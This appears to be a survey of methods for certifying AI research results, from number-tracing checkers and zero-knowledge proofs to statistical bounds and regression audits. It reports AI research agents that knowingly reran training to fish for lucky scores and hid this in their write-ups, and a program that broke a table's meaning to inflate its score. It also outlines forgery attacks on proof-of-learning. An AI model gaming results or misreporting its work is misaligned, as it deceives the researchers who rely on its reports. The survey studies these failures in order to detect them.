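To find out what was wrong with the numbers, the researchers labelled 256 of them by hand, from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and among the other 211, 158 matched the right result, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as some other quantity, and 6 appeared nowhere. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score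 of its new method. Others reported the result of a single run as the average of several.

A program that only checked whether each value appeared somewhere in the files would miss most of these errors. In the labelled samples, it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues made false numbers by adding 7 to the last decimal place of real ones, 88% still matched a value in the files.

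This also makes the four-in-five figure harder to interpret. An invented number will often match an unrelated entry by chance, so the annotators may have counted some inventions as misplaced results. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Conversely, the six missing numbers may not be inventions, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

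### Matching the words as well as the value

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built compares what the paper says about a number with how the files label it. It uses no language model, and works as follows:

1. It extracts each decimal number, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column header and caption.
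2. It looks in the result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores how well the words in the paper match the label of each entry it found.
4. It repeats the scoring for ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the number only if the real value scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten.

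If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words that label the entry, the score is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|).

Suppose C has eight words, E has five, and three words are in both. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3/√80, or about 0.34.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label half_chain_entropy_bits. This entry scored 0.38, higher than any of the false values, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

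The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators agreed with 78 of them. It is therefore not sound, though a certified number is very likely to be right. It is also far from complete. The researchers estimate that it certifies about 23% of the numbers in these papers and that most of the rest are traceable too, so the lack of a certificate does not mean a number is false.

A language model given the same evidence confirmed almost all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. These figures come from one benchmark, and two of the study's authors did the annotation.

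Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values into their papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them, which should make misplaced numbers rarer. A script can still pick the wrong entry, but its code shows which one it picked.

### Requiring evidence while the agent works

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that reports a task as complete only if there is a record of the run. Before the work starts, the system checks that the plan names the evidence that would show success. Afterwards, it uses MLflow, a program that logs experiments, to check that the run exists, finished and saved the required files.

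Chen tested EviBound on eight tasks. An agent that had only instructions to criticize its own work claimed success on all eight, but none passed verification. When the system checked only after the run, two of the eight failed. With checks before and after the run, seven passed, and the system blocked the eighth before it ran. The comparison partly measures record-keeping, because the agent that failed every time did not have to log its runs.

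EviBound is much better at detecting missing work than numbers attributed to the wrong run. Its check on measurements is optional and tests only whether a logged value falls within a stated range. The sample plan in the EviBound paper accepts any validation loss from 0 to 5. A paper that reported the baseline's score as its own could pass, because the baseline run did finish.

In *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a research system tags each number in its draft with the log line it came from, and a program compares the two values. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched. Most of the 12 failures came from misread text, such as the "80" in "80GB". The program allows a difference of 5%, so a reported 87.3 would match a logged 84. It also checks only the values, so a tag pointing to the baseline's result would pass if the number was the same.

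Rerunning the code is a harder test. Meng and colleagues had ScientistOne and four other AI systems write 15 papers each, three on each of five problems in computer systems. They reran the code from 12 of each system's papers, leaving out the three on a problem whose score depends on hardware speed. They also had language models judge whether all 15 papers from each system described the method their code used.

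| System | Scores that matched on rerunning (of 12) | Methods that matched the code (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 | 14 |
| DeepScientist | 11 | 5 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 | 12 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 | 3 |

Four of AI Scientist-v2's seven mismatches were misplaced numbers. In one, the delivered code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, a score from a side experiment with part of the method removed. Some mismatches in other systems had more innocent causes, such as missing helper files.

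A paper can report the right score and misdescribe how the program got it, as DeepScientist did. ScientistOne also did this once, describing a fixed routing procedure as a search guided by a language model. Meng and colleagues, who developed ScientistOne, adapted the other four systems to these problems themselves. They say that AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit and that this lowered its score for methods.

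Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, would replace the paper with a package of linked files that hold claims, experiments, code, raw results and failed attempts. A package can earn three levels of what they call the ARA Seal:

- At Level 1, a script checks that the required fields are present and that every link leads somewhere.
- At Level 2, a language model judges whether the experiments support the claims, without running any code.
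- At Level 3, an agent runs small versions of the main experiments without seeing the reported results, and checks whether its own results point the same way.

All 30 packages in the study failed Level 1 at first and passed within three rounds of repairs. This shows that the script finds gaps, but it would still pass a false number in the right field. To test Level 2, Liu and colleagues planted five faults in each of 23 packages, and the language model found 95 of the 115. It caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 5 of the 23 experiments listed as supporting a non-existent claim. None of the planted faults assigned one experiment's number to another. The model also graded leniently, and in 17 packages it rounded the average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

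Liu and colleagues did not test Level 3 separately. They use a figure from another of their experiments, in which agents working from such packages met 64.4% of the requirements for reproducing 15 papers, weighted by difficulty. Even if Level 3 worked perfectly, it could confirm that a method beats its baseline but not that it scores 87.3%.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an agent's log as weaker evidence than the work the agent delivers. Language models split the work into claims and propose checks, and an ordinary program combines the findings into a verdict. The program can mark the final result as verified only if at least one check has examined the delivered work. The system was tested on 36 computer tasks that an agent had attempted five times each, with some successes and some failures. It ranked a successful attempt first or joint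 first on 30 of the tasks, compared with 24 for a language model that only scored the logs.

An agent's log can be unreliable because the agent usually writes it. An agent could save the line "test accuracy 0.873" without testing anything, and the checker that matches words and values could certify the number. A reader who doubts the log needs evidence that the computation took place.

### Proving that a model earned its score

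Readers can check a reported number by rerunning the computation that produced it, but they may lack the computing power, or the producer may want to keep the model's weights secret. A succinct proof can help in both cases.

The producer first commits to the model and the test set by publishing their *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the producer later swaps the model, the new model's hash won't match the published one. The succinct proof then shows that the committed model classified, say, 873 of the 1,000 committed images correctly.

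To build such a proof, the producer turns the computation into equations. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, explains one way to do this, in which each statement becomes an expression that is 0 if the statement is true and positive if it is false:

- "a = b" becomes (a − b)²;
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the expressions for A and B;
- "A or B" becomes their product.

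A longer computation becomes a table with one column for each step. To show that 2² = 4, the table can list 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, with a pointer from each later column to the one before it. In every column, either the exponent must be 0 and the result 1, or the exponent must be one more than in the previous column and the result twice as large.

Suppose someone changes the last result to 5. For that column, the rule for exponent 0 gives (2 − 0)² + (5 − 1)² = 20, and the doubling rule gives (5 − 2·2)² = 1. Their product is 20 instead of 0, so the table is invalid. A neural network's table is much longer but also made of simple steps. Its last columns compare the network's answers with the correct labels and count the matches.

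Checking every column would take about as long as rerunning the computation. Succinct proofs avoid this by encoding the whole table in polynomials. The producer commits to the polynomials, and the checker asks for their values at a random point. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a single wrong entry almost certainly shows up. The producer must also prove that the values come from the committed polynomials. In most systems a hash of the commitment determines the random point, so the producer can't choose it and anyone can check the proof later.

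Like Freivalds' test, such a checker has a tiny chance of accepting a false result. The method also assumes that nobody can break the cryptography. A *zero-knowledge* version of the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the result.

*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to model evaluations. A company proves each of its model's answers on a dataset and combines the proofs into a certificate of the model's accuracy on that dataset. A customer who later uses the model can ask for a proof that an answer came from weights with the same hash as those evaluated. This lets the customer detect whether the company advertised one model's score but supplied a different model.

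The main obstacle is the time the producer needs to generate a proof. zkLLM, also from 2024, could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, and checking the proof takes seconds. At that rate, proving the results of a 1,000-question test that needed one pass per question would take about ten days on one machine.

Proving a whole training run takes far longer. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving the 3,125 steps in one pass through 50,000 images would take about a month, and training usually needs many passes. The final proof takes a fraction of a second to check, however many steps it covers.

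These proofs usually cover a slightly different model from the one its developers trained. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the producer scales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers. Rounding can change some answers, and the certified accuracy is that of the rounded model.

### Checkpoints from training, and how to fake them

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme for training, called *proof-of-learning*, that needs much less computation. The producer regularly saves the weights during training, along with the settings and a record of which data each step used. The checker starts from one of these checkpoints, repeats the steps up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If training takes 100,000 steps and the producer saves a checkpoint every 100, repeating ten of the 1,000 intervals takes 1% of the original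 computation.

The checker repeats the stretches of training in which the weights changed most. It accepts any difference in the resulting weights below a set tolerance, because even honest repetitions differ slightly. Jia and colleagues expected that faking a convincing series of checkpoints would take at least as much work as training the model.

Other researchers soon showed that an attacker could forge a training record with less computation. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues described an attack that starts with finished weights, which may be stolen. The attacker invents a path of closely spaced checkpoints leading to those weights, then alters the training examples slightly so that training on them barely changes the weights. If the tolerance is 0.01 and the invented path has length 5, a little over 500 checkpoints will keep every gap within the tolerance. When the checker repeats the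 training between two checkpoints, the weights barely move, so they end up close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

A group that included several of the original designers then found further attacks. In one, the attacker exploits the rule about large changes by adding a few genuine training steps with large changes. The checker selects those steps and doesn't examine the fake ones. Choosing stretches at random would stop this attack, but not the one with closely spaced checkpoints.

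In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a related scheme, *proof-of-training-data*. The producer commits to the data, and a random seed that the producer can't choose fixes their order. A network tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the checker also looks for this advantage in the checkpoint after a batch. It should be missing if the producer skipped the batch. Small additions to the data are harder to detect, which is a serious weakness for research results because a test set secretly added to the training data may be very small.

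### Finding the first disputed step

In *refereed delegation*, two producers run the same program, and the result is correct as long as at least one of them is honest. If they report the same result, the referee accepts it. If not, the referee finds the first step at which their runs differ. This method needs neither cryptographic proofs of the whole computation nor a tolerance.

Suppose the program has a million steps. Both producers give the referee a hash of the program's state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later, and the referee asks about step 750,000. If they differ, the runs diverged earlier, and the referee asks about step 250,000. About 20 questions are enough to find a step that both producers started in the same state but finished in different states. The referee runs that step to see who was wrong.

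One step of training a large model may still be too much work for the referee. *Verde*, a 2025 system for machine learning, therefore continues the search within the step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

The method takes at least twice as much computation as the original run, which is far less than a succinct proof needs. Its weakness is that it assumes an honest producer. If one company controls both agents, they could report the same false result, and the referee would have no dispute to settle.

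### Signatures from hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A reader who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn that a program with a given hash produced a given output. Running a program this way takes little extra time, so it is practical for large models.

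Anyone checking the result must then trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from current server processors by attaching a device to the memory. Anyone with a stolen key can sign a result that no program produced. This is a particular concern when the producer of the result owns the machine, because they have the most reason to falsify the result and the best opportunity to tamper with the hardware.

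### When honest runs disagree

Repeating a computation is a good check only if honest repetitions give the same result, and on graphics processors they often don't. The processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In half precision, which can't represent 2049, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Training repeats such operations billions of times, and each difference affects every later step.

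Under refereed delegation, two honest producers could report different hashes because of a rounding difference, and the referee would blame one of them. Allowing differences within a tolerance avoids this, but the fake checkpoints for proof-of-learning passed verification because they stayed within its tolerance.

Verde gets identical results from different processors by using its own versions of common operations, which always calculate in the same order but can run more slowly than the manufacturer's versions. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh described a different solution in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The producer calculates with extra digits and then rounds. If a value is almost exactly halfway between two rounded values, the producer records whether it rounded up or down, and the checker rounds the same way. For example,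 one processor might calculate 2049.0001 and another 2048.9999. In half precision, the first would round to 2050 and the second to 2048, but with the record both round to the same number. The researchers got identical results when they trained an image classifier and GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia processor.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the reported number is a running time. Readers also can't repeat a test of a commercial model after the company has withdrawn it.

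### Correct runs of bad experiments

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would show only that a stated computation gave a stated result. For a test score, the specification might be that a model with a given hash scored 87.3% on a dataset with a given hash. That could be true even if the model had been trained on the test answers. A proof of training could show that the test file was not among the training files, but it would miss a reworded copy of the questions, which would have a different hash.

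One of AI-Researcher's programs had to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. The program moved values between columns, which raised the score but destroyed the table's meaning. Rerunning the program would reproduce the inflated score, and a succinct proof would certify it. Meng and colleagues found the problem only because they also used language models to check the code for broken rules.

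A comparison can also be unfair even if every number in it is correct. A new method may beat the baseline by five points because the author spent a week tuning the method and an hour tuning the baseline. An automated reviewer accepted only 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, although every score that Meng and colleagues reran had matched. Across all five systems, the reviewer's most frequent complaints were that papers left out comparisons with published methods and that they tested a substitute for the real system. A certificate for a single run cannot show how many other runs the author made before choosing that one.

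## What a certificate can establish about a statistical finding

A score of 87.3% on 1,000 test images is a fact about those images. Researchers report it to support a claim about other images of the same kind, most of which nobody has tested the model on. A certificate can support this wider claim, but only with a margin of error and a small chance of being wrong.

### A fixed model on fresh data

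Suppose a model classifies an image correctly with an unknown probability p. A checker draws n images at random from the population that the claim covers and runs the model on them. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the chance that the score exceeds p by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). If the user accepts a chance of error δ, the margin is therefore

t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 1,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a score of 87.3% certifies an accuracy of at least 83.4% with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 15,000 images. The user doesn't need to know how the model works or how the producer trained it.

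Small tests can mislead an agent about its own progress. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes the notes of an agent training a language model to follow instructions. The untrained model scored 0.473 on a full test of 541 prompts. The agent then tested its changes on only 50 prompts and got a promising 0.52, but with a standard error of 0.07. When it went back to the full test, with a standard error of 0.021, the gain disappeared.

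The formula also requires the producer to finish the model before the checker draws the images. A producer who had seen them could store the answers in the model and score 100%.

### The best of a thousand

Selection can break this condition even if nobody looks at the test data. If 1,000 models guess the answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will probably score about 55%. A producer who publishes only that model and uses a margin of 3.9 points would wrongly certify an accuracy of at least 51%.

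The *union bound* corrects for this: the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each error. With 1,000 models, the user divides δ by 1,000 so that the sum is still 0.05. This raises the margin to 7.0 points, and the lucky model is then certified only for 48%. For a million models, the margin would be 9.2 points. Disclosed selection therefore adds only a few points to the margin. If the producer hides the selection, the reader cannot calculate the margin, and the certificate is void.

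This calculation assumes that all the models existed before anyone scored them. If an agent uses each score to design the next model, information about the test questions gets into the later models, and counting the models is no longer enough. A producer can avoid this problem by choosing the winner on one set of questions and scoring only that model on a separate set, which brings the margin back to 3.9 points.

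The winner of a comparison often loses its lead in a second test. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on three modified coding agents that came first in an initial comparison. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and even the +4.10 gain did not pass the study's test across software projects. The paper concludes that the leader of such a comparison "is ahead by selection".

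### Reruns that agents did not report

Selection can also exploit differences between runs of the same system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at the software problems in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at a setting meant to minimize randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs of the same system would score about 2.3 points above the average, a gap as large as many reported improvements.

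AI agents have used this to inflate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

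When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score better by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, so the scores in a write-up could come from different training runs.

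Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns and found that Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When they compared the methods after similar training times, the figure was only 15%.

A succinct proof would not have exposed the reruns, because a real run probably did produce each score.

Agents also mislead themselves when they treat lucky results as real improvements. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents built later experiments on 91% of the results they read as improvements, but only 16% of those results truly beat the best result so far. On a chip-design task, they built on 52% of such results, and 29% were real. The agents' verdicts may have mattered less on that task, because they also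 built on 60% of the results they read as no improvement.

### Committing to the analysis beforehand

A producer can rule out much of this selection by committing to the data and the analysis before seeing the outcome. Scientists call this *preregistration*. The producer publishes a hash of the analysis program and a plan that specifies the data, the number of runs and the result that would count as success.

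If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect by accident, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 64%. Committing to a single analysis in advance keeps the chance of a false finding at 5%. For a training method, the advance plan can require reporting the average of all runs, so that extra runs make the result more precise without inflating it.

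A commitment is worth little if the producer already has the data, because they could run all 20 analyses and then publish a plan for the one that worked. The data should therefore be new, or held by someone who releases them only after the producer commits. A producer might also file 20 plans and later mention only one, so readers need a public list of every plan filed.

Commitment doesn't improve the plan itself, which can still include a badly tuned baseline.

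### No failures in a thousand trials

Safety claims often rest on tests that found no failures. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the user can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate is much tighter than Hoeffding's 3.9 points, but it may still not be enough. At that rate, a system used ten million times a day would fail 30,000 times a day. To certify a rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

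The trials must also resemble the system's real use. If testers ask only ordinary questions, the bound does not apply to users who try to provoke a failure. It also doesn't apply if the system can detect a test and behaves differently during it. The trials must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials, which would allow a failure rate of up to 26%.

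Repeated attempts weaken this certificate, just as picking the best of several models does. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If developers make 20 superficial changes that leave the failure rate at 1%, and test each version on 300 new trials, the chance that at least one version passes is about 63%.

### Checking what someone else has learned

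A held-out score shows how accurate one model is, but a producer may also claim that no other model of the same type is much better. For example, a producer might claim to have found the most accurate rule for predicting a disease from any three of a hundred blood tests. This claim is about every such rule, and a user might need as much data to check it as the producer needed to find the rule.

In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked when a user can manage with less. They called the problem *PAC verification*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The producer and the checker agree on a class of rules. The checker can draw some labelled examples and question the producer before accepting a rule or rejecting the producer's help. If opt is the lowest error rate of any rule in the class, the checker must meet two conditions:

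- With an honest producer, it accepts a rule with an error rate of at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- With a dishonest producer, however much computing power they have, it accepts a worse rule with probability at most δ.

One simple method works if unlabelled examples are easy to get and the producer knows the correct label of every example. The user pays for labels for 300 examples, mixes them with 100,000 unlabelled ones, and asks the producer to label them all. The producer can't tell which labels the user already knows. By the zero-failure bound, if more than 1% of the producer's labels were wrong, the chance of it labelling all 300 known examples correctly would be less than 5%.

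If all 300 match, the user picks the rule that best fits the labelled pile. If at most 1% of the labels are wrong, each rule's measured error rate is off by at most 1 percentage point, so the chosen rule is at most 2 points worse than the best rule for the pile. The pile must be larger to be representative for a more complicated class of rules, but the user still has to buy only 300 labels.

This method needs fewer labels, but the user must still find the best rule, which can take a lot of computation. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that aim to keep the work manageable for both sides. One method is for rules that depend on only k of n yes-or-no inputs, like the rule about blood tests. The number of examples the checker needs grows with 2ᵏ but does not depend on n. A learner without help needs more examples as n grows,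 because there are more sets of inputs to rule out.

These results assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely and that the honest producer can get the label for any combination. These assumptions can be realistic when the labels come from running a program, but not when they come from patients, because a hospital can't obtain a patient with a chosen set of blood values on demand.

Checking does not always take many fewer samples than learning. Goldwasser and her co-authors found a class for which the checker needs as many samples as a learner, apart from a logarithmic factor. In 2023 Saachi Mutreja and Shafer proved a more general limit that applies when the examples may follow any distribution. The limit depends on the class's *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Learning takes on the order of d/ε² samples,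 and checking takes at least on the order of √d/ε². If d is 10,000, checking can therefore reduce the number of samples by at most a factor of about 100. The method with 300 hidden labels avoids this limit only because the 300 excludes the unlabelled examples.

### Claims about a whole distribution

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to checking whether samples fit a distribution someone has described. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur began studying proofs about distributions in 2018. In the most direct kind of proof, the producer lists the probability of each of N possible values. The user calculates the claimed property from the list, then tests the list against on the order of √N fresh samples.

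Suppose a producer claims that a program picks evenly among a million documents. If the user draws 5,000, they form about 12.5 million pairs, and about 12.5 of those pairs should be the same document drawn twice. If the program used only half the documents, there would be about 25 such pairs. The user can usually tell the difference after seeing at most 0.5% of the documents.

A full list of probabilities may be too long to send. In 2022 Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum showed that a much shorter exchange is enough to check some properties, including the number of different values that occur and the *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the values are. The user needs about √N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while estimating the same properties without a producer's help takes on the order of N/log N samples.

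An interactive proof may convince only the user who took part. In the labelling example, a later reader who sees the 300 matching labels can't tell whether the user showed them to the producer in advance, so the reader would have to repeat the test with new labels.

### Findings that depend on a few data points

Many findings in economics and other fields come from a *regression*, which fits a line or a weighted sum to data. The conclusion often depends on the sign of one coefficient, which might indicate whether a loan programme raised or lowered profits.

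The best-fitting line through the points (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (10, 10) has a slope of 0.92. Without the last point, the slope is −1. Naming that point certifies that the finding of a positive slope is fragile, because a checker can remove the point, fit the line again and see the sign change.

Finding such points by trying every possibility is rarely practical. A dataset of 400 observations has more than a billion sets of four, and at one second per regression, trying them all would take 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, instead estimate how much the result would change if each observation had slightly less weight. They then remove the observations with the largest estimated effect and rerun the analysis. The estimates may be inaccurate, but if the sign changes in the rerun, the finding is certainly fragile.

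Broderick and colleagues examined a study of small loans in Mexico and found that one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profits was positive or negative. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed some effects on health. They explain that this fragility arises when an effect is small compared with the noise in the data. It doesn't show up in the standard error and can persist in large samples. They would apply fragile findings more cautiously to other populations, but don't recommend discarding them.

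Failing to find such a set does not prove that none exists. If the example has two points at (10, 10), the slope is 0.95, and removing either one lowers it only to 0.92. Removing both changes it to −1. Methods that rank observations by their individual effects can miss groups like this, because removing one member has little effect while the others remain.

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, gave an exact method for finding how much data must be removed to bring a coefficient to zero, allowing fractions of an observation to be removed. Its running time is a power of the number of observations, with an exponent that grows with the number of variables. They proved that, under a standard assumption about computation, the exponent grows with the number of variables for every exact method. They also built faster methods that give upper and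 lower bounds on the amount of data, and tested them on Boston house prices with two variables at a time. Some conclusions survived the removal of as much as half the data, while others were fragile even though the earlier search had suggested they were stable.

Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, still found it hard to rule out small reversing sets once a regression had three or more variables. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made it practical to rule them out for regressions with hundreds of variables. Their method bounds the effects of removing observations separately, then the extra effect of removing them together. The bounds are valid for any dataset but may be loose. The table gives four of the paper's 14 examples.

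| Regression | Observations | Removing this many reverses the sign | Lower limit on the number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, first regression | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, last regression | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, first regression | 23,361 | 257 | 77 |

In the first row, earlier methods had found 110 observations, or 2.8%, whose removal reverses the conclusion, and the new method shows that removing up to 0.7% cannot reverse it. In the second row, the upper and lower limits are equal, so the smallest set whose removal reverses the conclusion has exactly five observations. The calculation for the first row took 25 seconds, and the one for the last row took about nine minutes. Readers can repeat these calculations but have to trust the program, because it does not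 produce a separate certificate that a simpler checker could test.

For a comparison of two AI agents on a benchmark, the audit can be trivial. If one agent does better than the other on 60 tasks, worse on 52 and equally well on the rest, it leads by eight. Removing nine of its wins puts the other agent ahead, and removing fewer than nine tasks cannot, because each removal reduces the lead by at most one.

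### Numbers that cannot be right

*Statcheck* is one of two simple tools that find errors in published statistics without access to the data. It recalculates p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.036, so a reported p-value of 0.01 must be a mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

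The *GRIM* test checks whether a reported average is possible for the reported sample size. For example, no model can get 87.3% of 120 questions right, since 104 correct answers give 86.7% and 105 give 87.5%. The number might still be correct if the author averaged several runs or awarded partial credit, so the reader has to know how it was calculated. With 1,000 questions, the test can't rule out any percentage reported to one decimal place, because all of them are possible.

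GRIM and statcheck can expose an error but can't confirm a result. Someone who invents 105 correct answers out of 120 and reports 87.5% will pass GRIM. Someone who invents a t-statistic and calculates the p-value correctly will pass statcheck.

### Measures, causes and other models

A correct number can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a test of honesty counts how often a model answers factual questions correctly. A model that knows more will get a higher score even if it is no more honest, and a held-out bound would certify the score without revealing the problem. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write that good measures are harder to design for agents because agents work in changing settings and often alongside other agents. They also mention a randomized trial by the research organization METR in which developers took longer to finish their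 tasks when they used AI tools, a result that a high score on coding problems would not have predicted.

An author may also name the wrong cause for a result. In InnovationEval, both write-ups explained their methods' mechanisms in detail, but these mechanisms did little. A later model, Fable 5.1, presented one change as its main innovation, but that change contributed little to its score. The usual test is to remove the component and train the model again. Even if the score falls, the component may have helped only because it made training longer, so the author must also compare runs of equal length. A certificate can confirm the score of each run, but it can't show that the author has ruled out every other explanation.

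Finally, a result for one model may not hold for others. Suppose a training method helps all five models that a researcher tries. Even if those five were a random sample of all models, the zero-failure calculation would rule out only failure rates above 45%. In practice, researchers use the models they have, and they cannot sample models that do not exist yet.

The result may not even hold for the same model in a different set-up. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which changing only the software that controls an agent and gives it tools moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on a single task and estimated that telling them apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The ranking reversed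 when the agents used a different model, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

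## Which AI research results could be required to carry certificates

A journal, a funder or an AI company could refuse results without a certificate. Such a rule makes sense only where most true results can have one, because otherwise it would exclude many true results. AI research results fall into three groups by this test.

Some results, such as theorems and constructions, are *certifiable now* because a person can write the whole claim as a specification and a known kind of certificate proves it. Most experimental results are *certifiable in part* because a certificate can cover one run, one sample or one small model, but the claim covers more than that. The remaining results are *not certifiable* because nobody can state their main point in a form that a program could test.

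Eigner and colleagues divide claims similarly, by how well existing tools can check them. They consider identities and inequalities with exact certificates mostly well covered, and most results in statistics and simulation partly covered. Claims that no tool can express, and empirical claims that need validation against data, are not covered.

| Result | Certifiable? | Certificate | Cost of checking | What stays unproved |
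|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Now | Formal proof | Usually seconds to hours of computing, plus a person's time to read the statement | That the formal statement matches the claim |
| Construction | Now | The object itself | Often under a second | That it is new, or the best possible |
| Proof that nothing better exists | Now | The solver's proof log | Often several times the solving time | That the solver's input describes the right problem |
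| Faster kernel | In part | Random tests in exact arithmetic | Usually minutes | The effects of rounding, and the speed on other machines |
| Benchmark score | In part | A succinct proof, or committed files to rerun | Seconds for the proof, a full rerun otherwise | How many other runs the author made, and accuracy on other data |
| Ablation | In part | Records of repeated runs with and without a component | As much as all the runs | Why the component helps |
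| Interpretability claim | In part, for small models | A proven bound on the model's behaviour | Millions of operations for a tiny model | That the explanation is the right one |
| Capability evaluation | In part | A transcript and a commitment to the weights | One run of the model | What else the model can do |
| Safety evaluation | In part | Results of randomly chosen trials | Hundreds to millions of trials | Behaviour on inputs unlike the trials |
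| Scaling extrapolation | No | None for the forecast | Seconds to recalculate the fitted curve | That the trend continues |
| Conceptual argument | No | None, except for steps that someone formalizes | Experts' time | The premises |

An *ablation* removes one component of a method and repeats the experiment to see what the component contributed. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a drop of 2 points means little. With ten runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the same drop is fairly convincing. A certificate can confirm all 20 scores, but the conclusion drawn from them may still be wrong. For example, two components may do the same job, so that the method fails only when both are removed. An author who removed them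 one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

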